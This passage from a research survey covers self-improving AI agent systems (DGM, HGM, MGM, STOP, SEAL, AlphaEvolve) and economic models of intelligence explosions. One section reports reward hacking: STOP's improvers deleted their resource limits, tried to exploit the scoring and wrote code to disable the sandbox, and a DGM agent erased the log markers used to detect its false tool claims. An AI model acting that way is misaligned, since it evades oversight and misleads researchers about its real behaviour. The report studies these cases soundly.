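The systems can't be ranked by their final scores because their underlying models and starting agents differ. HGM's CPU-hours also exclude the price of the model calls.

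### How much self-modification adds to plain search

The most relevant DGM experiment tested how much self-modification adds to plain search. In it, the original agent wrote every change, even as its descendants improved. That run reached 39% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% for the full system and 20% for the starting agent. Plain search therefore produced 19 of the 30 points gained, and self-modification added the other 11. On the Polyglot subset, plain search produced 14 of the 24 points gained.

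The archive mattered even more. The system reached only 23% on SWE-bench when it always built on its latest working version, and 39.7% when it always built on the best version so far. The second rule imitates an earlier system, SICA, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as using its best agent to make the next change.

However, the DGM run cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. Each run produced 80 new versions, but better agents qualify for longer tests, which probably explains part of the extra cost. A fairer comparison would give plain search the same $22,000. The extra money might not help much, since the gains from plain search tapered off early, but nobody can tell from these runs. There is also some evidence that the agents became better at making changes. About 51% of the DGM's new versions could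 still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made all the changes.

The hyperagent experiments repeated each run five times. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. The full system reached 71% on new papers, while the version with a fixed modifier stayed at 0%. The gap is so large partly because the starting agent gave its answers in the wrong format, which was the only reason it scored 0%. Random answers in the right format would score much higher. On a second task, designing rewards for training a simulated robot, the full system scored 0.372 and the version with a fixed modifier scored 0.213. This comparison is more informative because the starting agent already scored 0.06.

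Zhang and colleagues also tested the improver separately. They took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards, stopped them from modifying themselves further, and gave them 50 attempts to produce a good grader of olympiad mathematics. These hyperagents produced much better graders than the original hyperagent, which usually made no progress. In a further comparison, the researchers attributed nearly all of the benefit to the part that makes changes. The experiment is close to the swap test from the first section of this report, and it supports a real gain in the ability to make improvements. The original hyperagent was a weak baseline, though, since in most runs it could not even correct the format of the answers. Zhang and colleagues state that the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

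HGM and MGM are compared mainly with earlier self-modifying systems, so the results show whether they run the loop better, not whether self-modification itself helps. HGM beat the DGM by 56.7% to 53.3% on SWE-bench, a difference of two tasks out of 60. Its reduction in computing time is more convincing, since it used 517 CPU-hours and the DGM used 1,231. MGM then beat HGM by about nine tasks on Polyglot with the same number of attempts. But when Liu and colleagues removed MGM's comparisons between branches and kept its comparisons between tasks, it scored 74.6%, lower than the 77.9% scored by HGM, which makes neither type of comparison. One type may be harmful without the other, but random variation between single runs is a simpler explanation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of repeat runs.

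A long search may not be the best way to find a good scaffold. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that writes the tools it needs while it works on each task. The agent needed no long search beforehand, and it solved about five more tasks (8.3 percentage points) on a 60-task subset than the best earlier self-evolving agent.

### Why gains level off when the model is frozen

In all five systems, the underlying model's weights stay the same. A scaffold can help the model make better use of its abilities, but it can't give it many new ones. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. On half of them, the model finds a correct solution in 30% of its attempts, and on the other half it never does. With one attempt per task, it solves about 15. If the scaffold allows four attempts and always recognises a correct one, the model solves about 38. With eight attempts it solves about 47, and further attempts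 can't raise the total above 50.

Retries are one type of scaffold improvement, and some others help more. A tool that runs tests gives the model information it would not otherwise have, and a procedure that divides a long task into steps can make an otherwise impossible task manageable. The model still has to use the tool correctly and carry out each step.

The remaining problems also become harder to find. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which an agent consists of L parts, d of which are faulty, and each task needs k parts to work. The chance of solving a task is then

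((L − d) / L)^k

Suppose an agent has 20 parts and each task needs four of them. It solves about 6% of tasks when 10 parts are faulty and about 66% when two are. Over that span, the chance that a change to a random part hits a fault falls from 50% to 10%, so by the end nine in ten changes are useless or break something that worked. Better evidence about failures improves those odds, which is how MGM gets more out of 24 changes than HGM does, but the agent still runs out of faults to fix.

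The frozen model also writes the changes. A better scaffold can give it clearer evidence and more attempts but does not make it better at diagnosing failures, so the recursion improves only part of the improver. STOP's results got worse with GPT-3.5, whose diagnostic skill was too low.

Changing the model can matter more than continuing the search. The best scaffold from the DGM's SWE-bench run scored 50% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used during the run, and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Polyglot, where the DGM had developed a scaffold with o3-mini, switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet removed nearly all the benefit. The original scaffold scored 32.0% with that model and the improved one 33.3%, a difference of about three tasks out of 225. The improvements had apparently compensated for weaknesses in o3-mini that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not have.

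A system built on a newer model can also start ahead of where an older system finished. MGM's starting agent, which used the small 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 68.3% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. HGM had finished at 56.7% on the same tasks. The starting scaffolds may have differed too, so the model may not account for the whole gap.

MGM's rise from 50.8% to 93.2% on Polyglot shows that a scaffold can still make a large difference. That run could not have gone much further, whatever the model was capable of, because so few tasks were left to solve. The DGM started from a deliberately minimal agent, so part of its progress was rediscovering what human engineers had already built. Its final agent was roughly as good as the best open-source agents of the time but worse than the best commercial ones.

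### Changing the weights or the training code

A system can avoid the frozen-model limit if its loop changes the model. In SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model writes its own training examples from new material, sometimes with settings for the training run. The researchers' program trains the model on those examples and tests the result. If the update helped, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar examples. People still choose the learning method and the test.

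In one experiment, the model had to answer questions about a passage it could no longer see, so it had to rely on what its weights had absorbed. SEAL raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%, and its training examples worked better than those written by GPT-4.1. The experiment shows that a model can learn to teach itself facts from a text in front of it, but not that it can keep raising its general ability this way. Each trial also takes more compute than a scaffold edit, because it includes a training run.

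AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses the same loop as above to improve a user's program instead of its own. The user supplies the program and an evaluator that scores it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that language models write variants of the program, the evaluator ranks them, and the models build further variants from the best ones.

AlphaEvolve's work becomes self-improvement in a broader sense when the user's program helps to build AI. According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, AlphaEvolve has improved data centre scheduling, hardware circuit design, and the low-level code for matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computation in a neural network. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that some of this code was used to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself uses, and shortened training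 by about 1%. AlphaEvolve benefits only when Google trains a new model, and people still have to use the saved time and chips to make that model better.

| System | What improves | How a gain returns to the system |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | Code around the model | The next version uses it immediately |
| SEAL | The model's weights | The updated model writes the next training examples |
| AlphaEvolve | Code used to train models | A later model may be cheaper or better |

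### Why most accepted changes may not be improvements

Every version of the loop depends on its test, and even a fairly good test can accept mostly bad changes if good ones are rare. Suppose that 5% of proposed changes are real improvements. The test passes 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposals:

| | Proposals | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvements | 50 | 40 |
| Not improvements | 950 | 95 |
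| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

Only 40 of the 135 accepted changes, or about 30%, are useful. The test accepts only one in ten useless changes, but there are 19 times as many useless changes as useful ones.

A second test of the same quality would pass 32 of the 40 real improvements and 9 or 10 of the 95 other changes, so about 77% of the changes that passed both tests would be real improvements. But the system would have lost 18 of the 50 real improvements and done more testing. The second test also has to be independent of the first. Running the same tasks again reduces the effect of luck, but a change that exploits a flaw in those tasks will pass every time.

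The problem gets worse as the system runs out of easy improvements. If only 1% of proposals are real improvements and the test stays the same, 8 of them pass along with 99 other changes, so the share of passing changes that are real improvements drops to about 7%. A system that accepts every passing change can then get worse while its records show steady progress.

Small benchmarks make such errors likely. If two agents each have an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks, one will beat the other by five tasks or more about 40% of the time. The best of 80 such agents would typically solve about 39 tasks, instead of the expected 30, by luck. Real results vary less, because an agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, but the top score in a large archive is still likely to be too high.

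The DGM's Polyglot results are consistent with this. Its score rose from 14% to 38% on the subset that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. About two-thirds of the apparent gain carried over to tasks the system had never seen. MGM's best agent did just as well on the full benchmark as on the subset.

Keeping an archive of earlier versions reduces the damage from a false improvement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a version that scores well by luck is chosen as a parent more often, but its rivals stay in the archive. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) limits the damage further, because the lucky version's descendants are also tested and poor results lower the whole family's rating.

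### Raising the score without doing the task better

More testing averages out luck but doesn't correct a flaw in the scoring. A self-improvement loop keeps any change that raises the score, and sometimes the easiest way to raise it has nothing to do with the task.

In STOP, Zelikman and colleagues at first put the limits on the improver's resources in its own instructions. Later versions of the improver deleted the limits and tried to exploit the scoring, so the researchers moved the limits into the scoring function, which the improver could read but not edit. The model also sometimes wrote code to switch off the sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents a program from affecting anything outside it.

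A similar case occurred in a side experiment with the DGM. Zhang and colleagues wanted it to reduce hallucination, such as claiming to have run a tool when it had not. The scoring code detected false claims using markers in the agent's logs. One version of the agent removed the markers, so the code found no false claims and gave it a very high score. The agent's behaviour had not improved. It had changed the record used to judge it, as the Eurisko heuristic did when it added its own name to other heuristics' discoveries.

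If one of a hundred proposals disables the check, it may well get the highest score, in which case the loop will build on it. A better model makes this more likely in one respect, because it is better at finding flaws in the scoring code as well as in its own code.

Researchers can protect the scoring code from edits, as Lenat did in Eurisko, and read the changes that produce sudden gains. The DGM's main experiment needed this check because the model that diagnosed failures could see the hidden tests and could have passed the answers on to the agent. The researchers read the logs and changes and found no sign of this, and the gains on other benchmarks are also evidence against it.

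Even a protected test can favor changes that do not help on other tasks. HGM's Polyglot scaffold solved far more Polyglot tasks than the original, but Liu and colleagues found that it scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, where the original scored 16.7%. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the gain on Polyglot clearly did not carry over. MGM's scaffold did better, raising the score from 16.7% to 26.7%.

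*Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites two warnings about SWE-bench. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after a February 2026 audit found that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions. The second warning is a March 2026 note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, titled *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a shared codebase. The people who maintain the code want it not only to pass the tests but also to be readable, consistent with the rest of the project and easy to change later. A self-improvement loop that scores only test results does nothing to preserve these other qualities.

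### Why research judgement does not suit the loop

The loop works best when a computer can score a result quickly, with little computation, and in a way that is hard to fake. Code that multiplies matrices is close to ideal. A program can check the answer and time the calculation thousands of times a day. These tests also measure what the user wants, which is correct code that runs faster.

Even for such tasks, people have to do a lot of work before the loop can start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied how experts used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. The search itself was automatic, but the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions, because some requirements became clear only after early attempts had violated them.

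Research judgement consists largely of decisions of that kind, such as which question to investigate, whether a surprising result is an error, and when to give up on an approach. Their results may take months to appear. HGM used 800 task attempts in its smaller experiments. If each attempt were a month-long research project, 800 of them in a row would take about 67 years. Running them in parallel would save time but would still require the resources for 800 projects. It would also be hard to tell afterwards which decisions were good, since a project's outcome also depends on luck and on how skilfully the work was done.

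One way around the delay is to train a judge to predict what experts would say. The hyperagents' paper reviewer is a modest success of this kind. It agreed with actual conference decisions 71% of the time, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. But it learned to predict committee decisions, which can be wrong about which papers matter, and it learned from papers that were not written to score well with it. If a loop used this reviewer as its scoring function, it would keep whatever raised the predicted chance of acceptance, and after enough rounds that could be a style of writing instead of a better experiment. People would then have to check the reviewer against research results, the slow and expensive test it was supposed to replace.

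## When self-improvement speeds up and when it runs down

The loops in the previous section slowed as they ran out of easy improvements. A larger loop, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, could slow for the same reason, or each gain could bring the next one sooner. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reduces the question to a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

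Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. The rate of improvement is the ratio of the first to the second. An AI that works on its own improvement adds more optimisation power as it gets better. Progress speeds up if optimisation power grows faster than recalcitrance, and slows down if recalcitrance grows faster. The ratio can't be used on its own to make predictions, because neither quantity has a unit. But it does show how a very capable AI could improve slowly, if the remaining improvements are hard enough to find.

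In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked what return an AI gets when it reinvests its cognitive work in improving its own cognition. Suppose an improvement lets a system do one extra unit of research, and each unit of research leads to a further improvement worth half a unit. The gains of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero and add up to 2, twice the original gain. If each unit leads to more than one further unit, the sum has no limit.

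Feedback loops with poor returns are common. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay, gives the example of a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient. That saves $300,000 a year, so recovering the cost takes more than 16 years. The company's profits fund research that raises its profits, but the return is too low for runaway growth.

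### The standard growth model

Most recent work on the question uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research advances technology. For AI software, it looks like this:

dS/dt = k · E^λ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, meaning the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. E is research effort, k is a constant, and the left-hand side is the speed at which S increases. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

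growth rate of S = k · E^λ · S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress increases with research effort. Teams working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work, so doubling the effort usually produces less than twice the progress. With λ = 0.6, it produces about 1.5 times as much. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth from a given effort by about 29%.

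While people do the research, E depends mostly on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E depends on S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to S, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of S = k′ · S^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this with the returns parameter r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, each doubling of effort produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then supplies another doubling of effort, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

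The equation also gives the size of the effect. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a time T, ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, take the following times:

| λ | β | r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.76T | 0.54T | about 7.5T |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.7T | 3.5T | about 20T |
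| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25T | 0.04T | about 3.3T |

Exponential growth would take 10T. If T is six months, the ten doublings take a little under four years in the top row, ten years in the middle row and 20 months in the bottom row. So an r slightly above 1 does not imply an explosion in any everyday sense. Two loops with the same r can also accelerate at different rates, because the change in doubling time from one doubling to the next depends on λ − β. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is again 1.2, but ten doublings take 8.6T.

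The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this is really a model of a labour explosion. The AI researchers become cheaper and therefore more numerous, but not more intelligent. He considers the model something of a lower bound for this reason, since AI could also spend its effort on making itself smarter whenever that paid better. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, so his values of r are not comparable with those here.)

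### Why the formula reaches infinity

When r is above 1, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings take a finite total time. The formula puts S at infinity at the end of that time, a point mathematicians call a singularity. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the singularity comes at 3.4T, only slightly after the tenth doubling. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, it comes at about 15T.

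No real quantity of this kind can become infinite. Any task needs some minimum amount of computation, however good the software, and savings presumably become harder to find as software approaches that minimum. In the model's terms, β rises and r eventually falls below 1, so the curve flattens. Ord compares the model to exponential growth, which often describes the early part of an S-shaped curve very well but fails later. He doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinite value to occur.

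The ceiling could still be very high. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that better software could multiply effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) by about 10^13, or 43 doublings, before reaching physical limits. They equate this to about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The estimate is very uncertain, but even without a singularity, progress could accelerate dramatically before reaching the ceiling.

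Ord adds a limit that applies long before any ceiling. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a real loop has a generation time, the time needed to build one system and use it to work on the next. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading model takes about three months. If T is six months, λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the fourth doubling has to happen in about two months. One generation could bring several doublings at once, so progress could keep accelerating. But with a fixed generation time, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, and each brings a finite gain. The curve can only become vertical if the generation time approaches zero. Some software changes, such as fine-tuning a finished model, take much less than three months, so the generation time could shrink considerably before it reached a minimum.

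Growth can also be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. If dS/dt is proportional to S · log(S), the growth rate rises by a fixed amount with each doubling instead of by a fixed factor. Successive doublings then take times roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these times grows without limit, so S never reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord points out that the standard model can't produce this pattern because it assumes that dS/dt is proportional to a simple power of S. Accelerating progress would therefore not be evidence of a coming singularity.

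### How researchers estimate r

No company yet has AI doing all of its research, so researchers estimate r from the period when people did most of it. If research effort and software efficiency both grew at steady rates over that period, the extra effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty. In that case, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every six months and effort every year, r is 2.

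The research organisation Epoch AI has used this approach to estimate r for several areas of software. Davidson and colleagues, in a paper for the research group Forethought, report that these estimates range from 0.8 to 3.5. They also cite an estimate by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which adjusts for kinds of progress other than efficiency. On this basis, Davidson and colleagues think it about 50% likely that the software feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

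That range is too wide to determine whether self-improvement would speed up or run down. With λ fixed at 0.6, ten doublings would take less than 4T if r were 3.6, effectively an explosion, and about 590T if r were 0.4, effectively a complete stall.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), gives a more recent estimate. For language models, it assumes that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives an r of 1, exactly on the border. It also notes that both Epoch's study and a 2025 Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that software progress would not accelerate without additional feedback, such as AI adding to the research effort.

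Changing the efficiency figure changes the result a good deal. The studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite give quite different rates of progress, and if effort triples each year, they imply these values of r:

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at small scale | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, at the largest scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
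| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, newer estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Researchers infer software efficiency from the improvement that remains after they account for extra computing power, rather than measuring it directly. The difference between small and large scale in the table suggests that the effects of software and computing power can't be cleanly separated, because some methods help only in very large training runs. Some of what counts as software progress might not have happened if companies had not been buying more chips.

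The figures for research effort are no better, because companies publish little about how many of their staff do research and almost nothing about how much they spend on running AI for research. That spending may now be growing very fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had increased 100-fold in six months. If total effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, r is lower.

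The historical data also come from years when companies were adding both researchers and chips. The estimates therefore don't show what extra researchers would achieve without more chips, which is what matters for a software feedback loop where the compute for experiments is fixed.

### Is the present loop strong enough?

An r of 1 or more is enough only if AI does all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues wanted a test that also works while people are still doing much of the research, so they replaced that assumption with two measurable quantities. The loop sustains an acceleration if

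r × (research effort gained per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, doubling efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 more ECI points. If r is 1, those 4.5 points have to double the research effort for the loop to sustain itself, so each point has to add about 15%. (Percentages here are continuously compounded.) Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

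They estimate the actual gain with a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a later Anthropic survey, engineers reported getting four times as much work done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying the three quantities gives a loop strength of about 0.56, where 1 would be self-sustaining. Doubling efficiency currently raises research effort by about half, but the loop would sustain itself only if research effort doubled too.

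Even 0.56 may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the reported uplift very likely an overestimate. Research effort includes computing power as well as people's own work, so a fourfold gain in that work is a smaller gain in total effort. METR's survey of technical workers gave an uplift of 1.4 to 2, or 2% to 4% per point.

However, two reasonable changes would put the loop above the threshold. With an r of 2.1, from the bottom row of the table, each ECI point would need to add only about 7%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the first ten points brought a 1.4-fold uplift and the last six brought the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 17% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. When METR (2026) published a note about the paper in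 July, two of its authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more confident that the loop is weak. Using the same model, he concludes that it would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a loop strength between 0.1 and 0.2. In the calculation above, an uplift of 1.4 would give a strength of 0.14, but with the fourfold uplift the loop would need to become only 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself. Any such estimate therefore depends largely on how far one trusts staff reports of their own productivity. Naam says he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

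The economist Noah Smith summarises Naam's other arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Naam argues that AI can so far automate only short pieces of research, that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

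In the standard model, steady progress requires exponentially growing effort whenever β is above zero, but the self-improvement loop runs down only if β is larger than λ. So the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't show that the loop would run down. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for instance, human researchers would have to double their effort every two years to keep efficiency doubling every year. Yet if AI took over all the research, r would be 2 and each doubling would come sooner than the last.

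### Why the returns could fall

Estimates of r assume that future research will pay off about as well as past research did, but Cunningham and colleagues explain why a period of acceleration could be temporary. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each using 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times more efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Making it another ten times more efficient reduces the total only to 50.5. However much AI improves that step, the total can't fall below 50 until something improves the other one.

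A component can also reach its own limit. If the low-level code that runs a model on its chips already achieves half of the maximum possible speed, further work can at most double its speed. AI probably helps most with components like this, because a computer can check the results with little compute. New model designs may have much more room for improvement, but testing them takes more time and compute.

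In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches brings a sudden increase in the harvest, which ends when those branches are bare. Adding more robots of the same height would only strip the branches sooner. A better model is like a taller robot, so whether a system can keep improving itself depends on whether each generation finds enough new improvements to build a better one.

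The acceleration might also be limited to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities need to improve for the loop to continue, so AI could become far better at software and mathematics while improving slowly at work where results are harder to check. The researchers consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything, but say a narrow system might discover methods, such as much faster learning, that help everywhere.

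In the March 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert draws on his experience of building models to argue that, in hindsight, progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential. He agrees that AI has become central to developing new models and expects rapid progress from it, but he also expects friction to increase as more agents and computing power are added.

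Lambert argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as how well a model predicts text, but the best researchers balance many goals at once. He says that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful product, is in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging other abilities. He also recalls that when he was a doctoral student, there was a lot of excitement about AutoML, a field that aimed to automate the design of models, but it never changed his job.

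Lambert thinks the biggest problem is that running many agents at once brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Like Salvaggio, he expects copies of similar models to come up with similar ideas. In the standard model, this means a lower λ. With λ = 0.6, ten times as many agents produce four times the progress, but with λ = 0.3 they produce only twice as much. The loop would then accelerate only if β were below 0.3.

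People decide who gets the computing power, which is a smaller source of friction. Lambert doubts that a company would let AI systems run experiments from start to finish with billions of dollars' worth of chips. He concedes that this alone would not slow progress much.

These are plausible reasons for a low return, but Lambert does not measure any of them. AutoML is weak evidence about language models because, as Lambert acknowledges, they can already do far more of a researcher's work. The limit on how many tasks a person can assign matters only while people assign them. He thinks AI systems will soon run into the same limit when they direct other agents. This is possible, but the essay offers little evidence for it.

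### What a weak loop can still do

An r below 1 rules out lasting acceleration, but it allows a long period of unusually fast progress. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, r is 0.75. If full automation then immediately increases research effort tenfold, the growth rate jumps to 10^0.6 times its previous value, or about four times. It then declines as ideas become harder to find, returning to its old level only after efficiency has increased by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. Those doublings take about half as long as they would have at the old pace.

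*Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a similar result from a technical note on the Alignment Forum. With r set to 0.7 and no growth in computing power, the note's model still produced 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation. The size of this initial jump depends on how much research effort automation adds, and r determines what happens afterwards. So even if critics show that r is below 1, automation could still have a large effect.

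Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues that the jump would be large. Patel, quoted by Smith, says that AI already works at about ten times human speed and would not stop for nights or weekends, so an automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person. He also argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving major open problems within a few years. In both fields, he says, persistence and wide knowledge lead to many easy gains, and models can practise on problems whose answers a machine can check.

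The comparison with mathematics is less convincing for research judgement, which has no quick, reliable test. Also, with λ = 0.6, 50 times as much work would produce only about ten times as much progress, even if computing power for experiments were not a constraint.

Other loops could also strengthen a weak software loop. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that such a loop can contribute to an acceleration, or in principle sustain one alone, even if software research has a return below 1. Davidson and colleagues make a related argument about chips, putting the probability of accelerating progress at about 75% if AI automates both software and chip design, and at about 90% if AI and robots also automate chip production. These loops would be slower than the software loop, because making a large stock of new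 chips takes many months and building a new factory takes years.

Lambert, Naam, and Cunningham and colleagues all wrote before November 2026, when METR published a report on research inside Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of a recent acceleration in the company's progress, perhaps about 80%. If that is right, it undermines Naam's argument that there was no sign of acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues would need to redo their estimate of the gain per ECI point with newer data. It is much weaker evidence about r, because handing work over to AI raises research effort, so progress should accelerate during the handover even if r is 0.7. The difference between that and a higher r would become clear only once little work was left to hand over.

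## Limits set by computing power and by work AI cannot yet do

Automation could give a company the equivalent of ten times as many researchers without making its progress ten times faster. If an AI system thinks of a better way to train language models, the company still has to test it by training models with and without the change, which takes chips and time. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so the best ideas need bigger and slower tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

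AI researchers need chips too. If a company's stock of chips is fixed, every chip that runs an AI researcher is unavailable for experiments.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

A production function is a formula that gives the output from a set of inputs. One of the simplest is the Cobb–Douglas form:

progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here means all the thinking that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. Each quantity is measured relative to today's level, which is set to 1. With the same compute, ten times the labour would make progress 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast, and making progress ten times as fast would take about 66 times the labour.

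The exponents 0.55 and 0.45 are only illustrative, but spending suggests realistic values. If a company divides its budget as efficiently as possible, each input's exponent equals its share of the spending. Otherwise the company could make more progress by moving money from one input to the other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.7 for labour, because labour makes up about 70% of research spending in general. But AI companies spend unusually heavily on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Ten times the labour gives five times the progress with an exponent of 0.7, but only 2.2 times with an exponent of one third.

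The more general CES form, short for constant elasticity of substitution, has an extra number, σ (sigma), for how easily one input can replace the other. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the result. Cobb–Douglas is the borderline case where σ is exactly 1. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the CES formula becomes

progress = 1 / (0.5/labour + 0.5/experiment compute)

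As labour grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the second stays at 0.5, so even unlimited labour only doubles progress.

| Labour, with compute fixed | Cobb–Douglas | CES, σ = 0.5 | CES, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

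If a company loses half of its experiment compute, 76% more labour makes up for the loss under the Cobb–Douglas formula, because careful thought can always replace some experiments. Under the CES formula with σ = 0.5, no amount of labour is enough. Both formulas also assume that σ stays the same however lopsided the inputs become, and nobody has observed research with 100 times the usual labour per chip. Ordinary experience doesn't help much to tell the formulas apart, because all three predict nearly the same result when a company adds 20% more researchers, as the first row of the table shows.

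These examples ignore duplicated work, which the growth model in the previous section represents with λ. With λ = 0.6, ten times the labour makes progress 2.1 times as fast in the Cobb–Douglas example, and unlimited labour makes it 1.5 times as fast in the CES example with σ = 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ means for a software feedback loop in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In terms of the returns parameter r, measured for labour and compute together, the conditions are:

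| Value of σ | Software progress keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1, with a labour exponent of 0.55 | r is above about 1.8 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible. If it held, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion without help from AI.

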